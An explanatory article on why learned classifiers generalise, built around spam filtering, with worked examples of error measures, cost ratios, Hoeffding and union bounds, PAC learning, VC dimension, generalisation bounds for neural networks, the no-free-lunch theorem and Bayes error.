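# When learned classifiers work: representative samples, regular data and the case of spam filtering

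## What a learned classifier is, and the two conditions it depends on

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input. For example, a spam filter labels an email spam or legitimate, and a bank's fraud system labels a card payment genuine or fraudulent. Programmers can write such a rule by hand. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from examples that people have already labelled, and the result is a learned classifier. Its purpose is to label new cases. Whether it can do so depends on where the examples came from and whether the inputs have a steady connection with the labels.

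Spam filtering is the standard example. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the field, defines spam as unwanted communication meant to reach an indiscriminate target, directly or indirectly, "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". A spam filter is an automated technique for identifying spam to prevent its delivery. Mail that is not spam is called legitimate mail or, in some sources, ham.

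### Written rules and fitted rules

A mail server must sort each message before anyone reads it. In the setup Cormack describes, the filter processes messages one at a time, sending those it classifies as legitimate to the inbox and those it classifies as spam to a quarantine folder, which the user rarely or never opens. Users can report mistakes they notice, and the filter can use those reports.

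The obvious way to build the filter is to write rules for what spam looks like. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on this. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and making the rules stricter blocked more legitimate messages.

Written rules also fail in ways their writers do not foresee. When a spam campaign forged Cormack's address and flooded him with bounce messages, he set up a filter to block any message that quoted his address without his name. The filter was very effective, but it also blocked a foreign embassy's reply about a visa application, because the embassy had quoted his inquiry without his name. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, reduces the risk from any one rule by combining about 800 of them.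 Each rule has a score, and the program marks a message as spam when the scores of the matching rules total more than a threshold, typically 5. By the time of Cormack's review, SpamAssassin had switched to machine learning to set these scores.

With a fitted rule, people supply labelled messages, and a program rather than a person finds the properties that go with each label. Graham had not thought of "ff0000", the web code for bright red, but his program found that it was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. People must still decide what the program measures.

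### Ten messages

Ten invented messages are enough to fix the vocabulary.

| No. | Message | Contains "free" | Contains "meeting" | Label | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free prize, claim today | yes | no | spam | training |
| 2 | Free pills by post | yes | no | spam | training |
| 3 | Your free loan is approved | yes | no | spam | training |
| 4 | Meeting moved to Tuesday | no | yes | legitimate | training |
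| 5 | Notes from the meeting | no | yes | legitimate | training |
| 6 | Lunch on Friday? | no | no | legitimate | training |
| 7 | Free watches, this week only | yes | no | spam | test |
| 8 | Free meeting with a wealth adviser | yes | yes | spam | test |
| 9 | Are you free for a meeting at ten? | yes | yes | legitimate | test |
| 10 | Can you ring me tonight? | no | no | legitimate | test |

The label is the answer a person judged to be right. A feature is a measured property of the input. The only features this filter uses are whether the message contains "free" and whether it contains "meeting". Real filters use far more. Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* gives the example of a filter with one feature for every word in a dictionary. With 100,000 words, there are 2<sup>100,000</sup> possible inputs, so a new message will almost never match an old one exactly,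 and a program that only memorised its examples would be no use.

The program fits its rule to messages 1 to 6, the training set. Two simple rules label all six correctly. The one-word rule marks a message as spam if it contains "free". The two-word rule marks it as spam if it contains "free" but not "meeting". The training set therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule. Domingos calls testing on the training data the most common mistake among beginners. The remedy is a test set of labelled examples that the program does not use for fitting, here messages 7 to 10.

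On the test set the one-word rule marks messages 7, 8 and 9 as spam. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches. It caught both spam messages, so recall is 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter marks as spam. It marked one of two, so the rate is 50%.
- Precision is the share of messages marked as spam that are spam. Two of the three were, so precision is 67%.

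Messages 8 and 9 have identical features but opposite labels, so no rule based only on these two words can classify both correctly, however many examples the program is trained on.

Four of the ten messages in the table are spam that contains "free" but not "meeting". In the server's whole stream of mail, every such combination of features and label has some probability, and the distribution is the full set of those probabilities. It can only be estimated from a collection of messages, and ten messages give a poor estimate. The distribution includes the base rate, which is the share of all incoming mail that is spam. The base rate is one half in the table. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, cites figures from 16.6% to 88.2% for research collections, and suspects that the rate really does vary that much between people's mailboxes.

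### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly. Both rules make one mistake on the test set, so each has an accuracy of 75%. The two-word rule lets the wealth adviser's pitch into the inbox, while the one-word rule marks a question about a ten o'clock meeting as spam.

Few users would consider those mistakes equally bad. Deleting the pitch takes a second, but the person who never saw the question does not know to look for it. Fawcett points out that if the server deletes what it blocks, the message is gone without a trace. The damage also varies from message to message, which a percentage does not capture. Cormack's examples are an electronic ticket receipt, which the traveller will notice is missing and look for, and a message from a spouse to "come home right away", which is urgent. Graham says that for most users, missing a legitimate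 message is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. He adds that better filters make each false positive more dangerous, because users stop checking what the filter has caught.

Large providers still mistake legitimate mail for spam. For two days in April 2025, a machine learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, marked legitimate emails from Adobe as spam because they resembled spam (TechRadar, *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*). On 5 February 2026, the service began quarantining legitimate mail as phishing. Microsoft blamed detection criteria that it keeps revising as spammers grow more sophisticated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026).

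Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, put the difference into a single number, λ (lambda): blocking one legitimate message costs as much as letting λ spam messages through. They chose its value by what happens to blocked mail. If the server deletes it at once, they set λ at 999. If the server returns it and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, λ is 9, or 1 for a recipient who does not care about the sender's trouble. Applied to the four test messages, the first two of those values that a user could live with give this:

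| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Cost at λ = 1 | Cost at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word rule | 100% | 50% | 75% | 1 | 9 |
| Two-word rule | 50% | 0% | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2 |

At λ = 9 the one-word rule is worse than having no filter, although its accuracy is higher.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues found something similar when they tested a learned filter on 1,099 real messages that one of them had received. At λ = 999, where each legitimate message counts 999 times, the filter's best accuracy was 99.475%, while using no filter scored 99.922%. The filter's weighted error rate was therefore nearly seven times as high. At λ = 1 and λ = 9, the same kind of filter was well worth using.

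A skewed base rate can also make a filter look better than it is. Where 88.2% of the mail is spam, a rule that marks every message as spam is 88.2% accurate but delivers no mail. If a user will accept no false positives, the filter's recall falls. On *Spambase* (1999), a standard collection from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, between 20% and 25% of the spam then gets through.

### The two conditions

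A learned classifier can be trusted on new cases when its training examples resemble those cases and the relationship between inputs and labels follows a stable, regular pattern.

Ideally, the examples are a representative sample, drawn by the same process that will produce the cases to be classified. With enough such examples, statistical theory can put a limit on how far the classifier's error on new cases is likely to exceed its error on the examples. The relation between inputs and labels is "regular" if it holds in unseen cases and the learner can express it with the features it has. Messages 8 and 9 show what happens when the learner cannot express the relation.

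Cormack notes that the usual method of learning assumes correct labels and an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sample, in which each example is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Mail never meets this ideal exactly. A filter has to classify future messages, which nobody can sample, so in practice the training mail has to be similar enough to those messages.

Spambase shows how a sample can fail to be representative. Its 4,601 messages include legitimate mail from the work and personal files of particular people, so the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 count as signs of legitimate mail. One of the collection's four creators is George Forman. Classifiers typically get about 7% of Spambase wrong, which is respectable. But if a hospital in Leeds installed one of them, hardly any of the staff's real mail would contain either sign, and a spam that opened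 "Dear George" would be treated as more likely to be legitimate. The classifier would have correctly learned a connection in the original mailboxes that didn't apply at the hospital. For a general filter, the UCI Machine Learning Repository suggests either hiding such words from the program or collecting legitimate mail from a very wide range of people.

A mismatch between training and test data can harm one part of a classifier more than another. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) describes detectors for malicious email that researchers trained on several collections and tested on one they had left out. One measure was the chance that a detector scores a random malicious message higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For one detector, this ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the collection, and its average of 0.71 was close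 to the 0.73 from an ordinary random split. The ranking therefore transferred fairly well to new collections, but the cut-off between "malicious" and "harmless" did not. On one collection that contained only malicious mail, accuracy was 0.29. Tests of this kind are uncommon. *AURA* (2026), which reviews the literature on spam and phishing, finds that most evaluations still use test mail from the same distribution as the training mail.

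Regularity fails if, for example, someone labels the server's mail by tossing a coin for each message. Past tosses carry no information about future ones, so every rule will be right about half the time on new messages, however large and representative the training set is.

The training score may not reveal this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier, a neural network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers, to sort pictures into ten classes. Trained on the true labels, it got 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still got 100% of the training pictures right, having in effect memorised them, but it got only 9.78% of the test pictures right, where guessing gives 10%. The textbook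 *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that no statistical relationship connected the training labels to the test labels, so nothing the network learned could carry over.

Real mail has a milder form of the same problem. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another could reasonably want. A single filter for all users is given the same message under both labels, so even the best possible one does badly on it. Unlike the result of a coin toss, though, the label depends on who is reading, so a filter that takes the user's preferences into account has a regularity to learn.

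### Why spam became the teaching case

Spam is easy to collect. Fawcett, urging data-mining researchers to work on spam filtering, observed that anyone can attract spam by advertising an email address, whereas companies seldom release their transaction records and he knew of no public dataset of genuine fraud. Legitimate mail is harder to share because it is private. To protect privacy, Androutsopoulos and colleagues published their messages with every word replaced by a number, which preserves the word counts but makes the contents very hard to recover.

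Labels are also easy to collect. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one ordinary and one for spam, so that users label their mail as they delete it. Such labels contain mistakes; Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misjudged about 3% of a random selection of their own messages.

The early filters also worked. On the same 1,099 messages, the 58 keyword patterns supplied with Microsoft Outlook 2000 caught 53% of the spam, while the learned filter, set for λ = 1, caught about 84% at similar or slightly better precision. Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought this might surprise people, because a message is spam if it is mailed blindly to thousands of strangers, whatever it says. A filter that reads only the text can still succeed because spammers habitually use distinctive language and write about distinctive topics.

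Spammers have good reason to change their messages in response to filters. Cormack calls the purposes of spam and spam filters "diametrically opposed", because spam is effective if it evades filters and a filter is effective if it recognises spam. He reports that spammers routinely install common filters such as SpamAssassin to test their messages before sending them. Most things that people train classifiers to recognise, such as tumours in scans, do not change in response to the classifier. Spammers cannot change everything, however, because a spam message has to deliver a payload, such as a product name, a web link or a telephone number, and that payload can itself help a filter to identify the message.

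## Why a representative sample lets a classifier predict new cases

The one-word rule mislabeled one of the four test messages, an error of 25%. Whoever runs the mail server needs to know how often the rule will mislabel mail that has not arrived yet. The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a message drawn from the distribution. Its sample error is the share of messages it mislabels in one collection. As Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree*, nobody can compute the true error, because the distribution is unknown. The sample error is easy to compute, and under the right conditions it is a good estimate of the true error.

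The standard condition is that the sampled messages are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and that new mail comes from the same distribution. Mail can easily violate independence. If a spammer sends one pitch to 500 employees, the server receives 500 messages, but together they provide little more evidence about spam in general than one message would.

### How far a test result can be from the true error

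Suppose someone fixes a classifier before looking at the test messages. It then has the same probability of being wrong on each message, so the number of mistakes behaves like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Over many tosses, the share of heads settles near the coin's bias. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large gap:

P(|sample error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nt²</sup>

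Here n is the number of test messages and t is the size of the gap. To turn this into a margin of error, choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ (delta), set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If a filter gets 6% of the 1,000 messages wrong, its true error is probably between 1.7% and 10.3%. The 95% means that at least 95% of the test sets one might draw would give a sample error within 4.3 points of the true error.

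For four test messages the margin is 68 points, so the earlier result of 25% tells us almost nothing about the one-word rule.

The formula does not include the size of the mail stream or anything about how the classifier works. A sample of a thousand messages from a large provider's mail is therefore as informative as a sample of a thousand from a small firm's mail. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages.

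Each measure also has its own sample size. If 500 of the 1,000 test messages are legitimate, the false positive rate is calculated from those 500, and its margin of error is 6.1 percentage points.

### When the test finds no mistakes

A margin of several percentage points is too wide for a mistake that should happen less than once in a thousand messages. A different calculation gives a tighter limit for rare mistakes. Suppose a filter lets through all 3,000 legitimate messages in a test. If its actual false positive rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. That probability falls to 5% when p is 0.0998%, so the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, which covers error rates of every size, gives a limit of about 2.5% for the same test.

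A false positive rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because someone who receives 100 legitimate messages a day would lose one every ten days. At the strictest cost ratio, λ = 999, and with half the mail spam, even a filter that catches all the spam is worth having only if its false positive rate is below one in 999. A test in which the filter blocks none of 3,000 legitimate messages is just enough to establish that. The 1,099 messages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used were too few. Even if all of them had been legitimate and the filter had let them all through, the upper limit on the false positive rate would have been 0.27%.

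### Why the training set flatters the classifier

These calculations do not apply to the training set, because the program chose its rule based on how well it did on those messages. Bazinet and colleagues write that when the choice of rule depends on the data, the sample error becomes a biased estimate of the true error.

The bias is easiest to see in a program that memorises its examples, but choosing among many rules has a similar effect even if none of them memorises anything. Imagine 1,000 rules that each label messages by tossing a coin. The chance that a given rule labels ten messages correctly is one in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. A program that chose that rule would report a training error of zero, although the rule's true error is 50%. Domingos gives the example of 1,000 mutual funds that each have an even chance of beating the market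 in any year. One of them will quite likely beat it ten years running by luck.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if a program chooses among M rules, the probability that any of them has a sample error more than t away from its true error is at most M times the limit for one rule. Solving for t as before gives:

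t = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

This margin covers all M rules at once, so it covers whichever one the program picks. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 999,000 rules of the form "contains this word but not that one". With a million rules and 10,000 examples, ln(2M/δ) is 17.5 and the margin is 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 points for a single rule fixed in advance. The margin only about doubles because it depends on M through its logarithm.

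| Examples | One fixed rule | Choice of 16 rules | Choice of 1,000,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 18.0 points | 29.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.7 points | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

There are sixteen possible rules based on "free" and "meeting", because a message can have four combinations of the two features and a rule can give each combination either label. For a dictionary of 100,000 words, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2<sup>100,000</sup>, and even the logarithm of that number is so large that the margin is useless. The program must therefore choose from a smaller set of rules, which helps only if the set contains a good one.

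The union bound is also pessimistic. Domingos applies it to decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. With 100 yes-or-no features and trees of up to ten levels, the bound requires half a million examples to guarantee an error below 1% with 99% confidence. He says a small fraction of that is enough in practice.

The same problem arises when people reuse a test set. An engineer who tries 200 settings of a filter on 1,000 test messages and keeps the best has chosen among 200 rules, which widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.7 points. If she uses each result to pick the next setting, even that margin may be too small. Domingos advises setting the test data aside at the start and using them only at the end. When labelled messages are scarce, he suggests cross-validation, which involves dividing them into, say, ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, repeating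 this until each part has served as the test, and averaging the results. But using cross-validation to make too many choices also leads to overfitting.

### Probably approximately correct learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) turned this kind of guarantee into a definition of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose some rule in a given class produces the correct labels. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose true error is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The algorithm must do this for every rule in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ above zero, and the number of examples it needs must not depend on the distribution. Valiant also required the running time to stay feasible, growing no faster than a polynomial as the required accuracy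 and confidence increase.

One of Valiant's algorithms learns from positive examples alone. Reduced to the two words of the running example, it starts with four conditions that a spam message might have to meet: it contains "free", it does not contain "free", it contains "meeting", it does not contain "meeting". The algorithm then removes every condition that any message in the training spam breaks. Messages 1, 2 and 3 all contain "free" and not "meeting", so two conditions remain, which together form the two-word rule. By Valiant's formula, 760 spam messages are enough for 95% confidence that the learned rule misses at most 5% of spam, whatever kinds of spam are common.

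That guarantee holds only if some rule of this form is exactly right. If message 8, the wealth adviser's pitch, had been in the training set, the algorithm would have removed the condition "does not contain 'meeting'" and returned the one-word rule, which blocks the question about a meeting at ten. Later versions of the theory don't assume that a perfect rule exists, and instead compare the learned rule with the best rule in the class.

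Under a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, a program given enough examples will probably either return a rule that does well on new cases or fail to find any rule that fits the examples. Domingos points out that fitting a particular training set does not make a rule likely to do well on new cases.

The union bound doesn't work for an infinite number of rules, such as "mark as spam if the share of capital letters is above t" for every possible t. Theorists instead use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The capital-letter rules have a VC dimension of 1. Given two messages, no threshold marks the one with the smaller share of capitals as spam while passing the other.

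Suppose a filter plots each message as a point, with the count of "free" on one axis and the count of "meeting" on the other, and separates spam from legitimate mail with a straight line. These rules have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in every possible way but can't do so for any set of four points. Farchi (2017), a researcher at IBM, uses this example in *ML concepts and pitfalls*. Broadly, the sample error is reliable when the number of examples is many times the VC dimension, even if there are infinitely many rules. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

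### What "representative" means

Whether a sample is representative depends on how it was drawn. Farchi therefore asks whether the "generative process that created the data" reasonably matches the way data will arrive in use. That process includes everything that determines which messages are collected, such as an earlier filter that removed the obvious spam.

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the sample is drawn at random, and a sample that merely looks typical does not meet that condition. If an administrator at the hospital in Leeds picks 1,000 messages by hand to look like ordinary hospital mail, she will probably leave out the strange ones. A random 1,000 might look wrong to her because it includes nothing from the pharmacy, for example, but the 5% chance of failure already allows for unlucky draws.

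A large number of examples is not enough either. If the administrator tested the filter on a million messages from a software company, the margin would shrink to 0.14 percentage points, but it would apply only to the filter's error on that company's mail.

The distribution can be anything. Valiant assumed only that nature determines it, and he illustrated the point with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn contains ten types of marble in unknown proportions. After about 2,900 random draws, there is a more than 99% chance that the types not yet seen make up less than 1% of the urn. This is true whether the types are equally common or one dominates. However, the calculation no longer applies if new marbles are added to the urn after the last draw.

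Wang (2023), in the university course *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same condition to all of machine learning. Some guarantees hold without a fixed distribution, but they compare a learner with the best fixed rule in hindsight and do not limit its error on future cases.

A held-out test can easily fail to show whether the training sample represents future mail. If an engineer shuffles a mail archive and holds back a tenth of it, the training and test messages match because both are random samples of the same archive. The test then measures the error on mail like the archive's. Training on the older messages and testing on the latest month is more informative, since it measures the error on mail that arrived after the training data. But mail that arrives after that month may differ again.

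Farchi observes that people usually assume a system will receive inputs from its training distribution, and argues that they need to test this assumption too. He recommends monitoring the data for drift with a statistical test that does not depend on the classifier. Such a test can detect that this week's mail differs from last month's, but it cannot show that next week's mail will match, because no sample drawn today contains any of it. Confidence about next week's mail requires a reason to think that the process producing it will stay the same, and spammers are paid to change that process.

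### Do the bounds say anything about large neural networks?

For large neural networks, this theory can give absurdly large margins. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million adjustable numbers on 50,000 pictures. If each number takes up 32 bits, the network can express up to 2<sup>51,200,000</sup> rules, and the union bound gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, such a bound is true but useless, and researchers call it vacuous.

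More refined methods can fail in the same way. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that a classical bound based on a network's weights came to 946.8% for an image classifier whose test error was 0.82%. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or too hard to compute. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' network could also fit random labels, so a bound that applies equally to every rule the network can express cannot explain why it did well with the true labels.

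One way out is to stop treating all rules alike. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) state a more general bound, in which each rule h has a weight P(h), chosen before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to no more than 1. For error rates, the true error then exceeds the sample error by at most:

√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

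Equal weights give a one-sided version of the union bound. If the weights instead give more weight to rules with short descriptions, a network that compresses well gets a small margin, however many other rules it could have expressed. The compression has to be severe, because with 50,000 examples a margin of ten points requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits, and the uncompressed network takes 51 million.

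Researchers have nevertheless produced non-vacuous bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces this work from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained such a bound for a small network that read handwritten digits, to bounds for large language models. Many of these bounds apply only to an altered version of the network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound applied to a network with random variation in its weights, and a bound for LLaMA2 applied to a copy compressed to two bits per weight.

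Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted only the changes that further training makes to an existing language model. They made those changes, on average, 14,796 times more compressible than in the fully trained versions. On tasks such as mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they were trained to imitate.

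Language adds another difficulty because the words in a text are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) and Finzi and colleagues avoid the i.i.d. assumption by bounding the error in predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. These bounds cover new continuations of the same texts, a weaker guarantee than one for new texts. Finzi and colleagues also calculate that the margin shrinks as models and their training data grow together.

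A bound on prediction error can be non-vacuous and still very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits for the language model GPT-2 Small. Random guessing scores 15.62 bits on the same measure, and the model's measured score was 7.37.

Two approaches from 2026 limit the error of the unaltered network. In one, Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler stand-in whose error they can bound, then use unlabelled data to estimate an upper limit on how often it disagrees with the network. The network can be wrong only where the stand-in is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the two limits gives a limit on the network's error.

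In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the stand-in from a network's internal representation. They divide the training pictures into five parts and train five more networks, each without one part. They label each left-out picture by a vote among the training pictures closest to it in the last hidden layer of the network trained without it. Their bound adds the vote's error, the vote's disagreement with that network, and that network's disagreement with the one trained on all the pictures. On a standard set of pictures in ten classes, the bound came within 8.0 points of the test error.

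The bound is a weaker guarantee of accuracy than an ordinary test, which could measure a finished network's error to within 1.4 percentage points using 10,000 labelled pictures. It is more useful as an explanation. When Göring and colleagues deliberately destroyed the grouping of similar pictures inside the network, it still labelled all its training pictures correctly but no longer generalised, which is good evidence that the grouping matters. But they can measure the grouping only after training, so they cannot use the bound to predict from a network's design that it will generalise. The objection holds for bounds that count every rule a network can express, but it does not rule out useful bounds of other kinds.

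Even the tightest of these bounds need a sample from the distribution they cover. Göring and colleagues say that their method extends to distribution shift because it also gives useful limits on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of pictures for a widely used test. But they got that result by building a new classifier from some ImageNet-V2 pictures and evaluating it on others. They did not show that a guarantee from the old collection carries over to the new one. Zhu and colleagues state that their bound for a new distribution requires labelled examples from that distribution, and they leave environments that shift between training and use to future work.

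## Why the data must also contain regularities

A representative sample makes the measured error rate accurate but does not lower it. If a filter gets half of its test messages wrong, a larger test will only confirm that it gets about half of all messages wrong. The error can be low only if the labels in the training set carry information about the labels of messages the filter has not seen.

### Eight possible messages

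Suppose the mail server records three features of each message: whether it contains "free", whether it contains "meeting" and whether it contains a web link. If we ignore everything else, there are eight possible messages. Suppose the label depends only on these features, and the training set includes five of the eight, all with correct labels.

| Contains "free" | Contains "meeting" | Contains a link | Label |
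|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | spam |
| yes | no | no | spam |
| no | yes | yes | legitimate |
| no | yes | no | legitimate |
| no | no | no | legitimate |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen |
| yes | yes | no | unseen |
| no | no | yes | unseen |

The one-word rule (spam if it contains "free") and the two-word rule (spam if it contains "free" but not "meeting") both fit the five known labels. They give different labels to the two unseen messages that contain both words.

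The three unseen messages can be labelled in eight ways, and the five known labels rule out none of them. Each unseen message is spam in four of the eight and legitimate in the other four, so if all eight are equally likely, any guess about a message is right half the time. Every learner therefore averages 1.5 right out of three. The table shows this for the two rules and for a "contrary rule", which agrees with the one-word rule on the five known messages and gives the opposite answer on the other three.

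| True labels of the unseen messages, in the order above | One-word rule | Two-word rule | Contrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam, spam | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| spam, spam, legitimate | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| spam, legitimate, spam | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| spam, legitimate, legitimate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| legitimate, spam, spam | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| legitimate, spam, legitimate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| legitimate, legitimate, spam | 0 | 2 | 3 |
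| legitimate, legitimate, legitimate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible labellings, every learning algorithm has the same error rate on inputs outside its training set. This general result is called the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739–1740 that past experience gives us no reason to infer anything about objects we have not experienced.

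Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. Domingos considers a million examples with 100 yes-or-no features, which leave 2<sup>100</sup> − 10<sup>6</sup> inputs unlabelled. Without further information, no method of labelling them beats tossing a coin. Farchi gives a similar result for the error over all inputs, including those the learner has seen. If all inputs are equally common and the learner sees at most half of them, its average error over all labellings is at least 25%, so its error must be at least that high for some labelling.

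The theorem even applies to the choice between learning methods. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who uses cross-validation in reverse, picking the method that does worst on the held-out data. Averaged over all labellings, this scientist does just as well on unseen cases as one who picks the best method. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a case in which reverse cross-validation does better, and that nobody would prefer it. He argues that our preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

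This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a random sample will be misleading. The inequality does not give the probability that the labels follow a regular pattern, given the sample we have. Someone certain that every label was a coin toss would attribute a perfect test score to luck and still expect the filter to misclassify half of the remaining messages. But anyone who thought a regular pattern even slightly possible would treat the same score as strong evidence for it.

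### Inductive bias

In the table, each rule gets all three unseen messages right in one case and all three wrong in another. The rules differ in their inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to favour some patterns over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner succeeds when the data contain the regularities it favours.

Wolpert expresses this as a sum of the learner's scores under each labelling, each multiplied by the probability of that labelling. Suppose there is a 50% chance that "free" always means spam, as in the second row of the table, and the other seven labellings share the rest equally. The one-word rule then averages 2.14 right out of three, the two-word rule 1.29 and the contrary rule 0.86. If the labelling that suits the contrary rule had the 50% chance instead, that rule would average 2.14. So a learner benefits from some labellings being more likely than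 others only if those are the labellings it favours.

A lookup table is an example of a learner whose bias is of little use. It stores every training message with its label and treats any other message as legitimate. It makes no mistakes on the training set if identical messages have identical labels, and it catches further copies of known spam. But it misses all spam with new wording, even if the training set contains no errors. The one-word rule stores much less and can still label a new message, because it relies on "free" meaning the same thing in new messages as in old ones.

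Domingos says that quite general assumptions are often enough, for example that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. The assumptions need not be exactly true. In one experiment, he used data with 64 yes-or-no features and labels determined by a set of if-then rules. He compared a learner that searched for such rules with naive Bayes, which treated each feature as separate evidence, a wrong assumption for these data. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes was still more accurate, because the rule learner had so many possible rules to choose from that it needed more data to avoid overfitting.

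A learner can also miss a clear regularity in the data. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it has two particular features, and the filter also records 98 irrelevant ones. A filter that copies the label of the most similar training message will do little better than guessing, because the irrelevant features mostly determine which message is most similar.

### The lowest possible error

Sometimes the features do not contain enough information to determine the label, as with mail that some users want and others consider spam. Suppose a company's staff all receive the same newsletter, and half of them want it. Any filter that uses only the text will misclassify half of the copies. If the newsletter makes up 4% of the company's mail, it adds two percentage points to the error rate of every such filter.

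The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve with a given set of features. A classifier achieves it by giving each input its more probable label, as Farchi shows, but is still wrong whenever the less probable label is the true one.

When half the mail is spam, there is a simple formula for the Bayes error. A filter makes mistakes by missing spam and by blocking legitimate mail, so:

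error = ½ (1 − recall) + ½ (false positive rate) = (1 − (recall − false positive rate)) / 2

The error is therefore lowest when the gap between recall and the false positive rate is as large as possible. The largest gap that any rule can achieve is the total variation distance between spam and legitimate mail. To calculate it directly, take each possible input, find the difference between its share of the spam and its share of the legitimate mail, add up the sizes of these differences and halve the total. This gives:

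lowest error = (1 − total variation distance) / 2

The lowest possible error is 1% if the distance is 0.98 and 25% if it is 0.5. At a distance of 0, the filter cannot distinguish spam from legitimate mail and can do no better than guessing.

As an example, we can treat the ten messages from the first section as the server's whole mail stream. Of the five spam messages, four contain only "free" and one contains both words. Of the five legitimate messages, two contain only "meeting", two contain neither word and one contains both. The one-word rule has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%, while the two-word rule has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0%. The gap between recall and false positive rate is 0.8 for both rules. No rule based on these two words can do better, so the lowest possible error is 10%, which comes from the one unavoidable mistake on messages 8 and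 9.

The formula does not apply when the base rate is far from one half, because a filter that gives every message the more common label can then have a low error even if the features are useless.

The Bayes error depends on the features as well as the mail. If the wealth adviser's pitch contained a link and the question about the ten o'clock meeting did not, a feature that records links would separate the two messages. An extra feature never raises the Bayes error, although it may make the best rule harder to find. Senders who imitate legitimate mail can raise the Bayes error by making the two classes more similar.

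Nobody can calculate exactly the lowest possible error on real mail (the Bayes error), because that would require the probability of each label for every possible input, and Farchi points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. But a working filter's error rate gives an upper limit. In Graham's search for the word "click", recall exceeded the false positive rate by 0.785. If that held for all his mail and half of it was spam, the Bayes error was at most about 11%.

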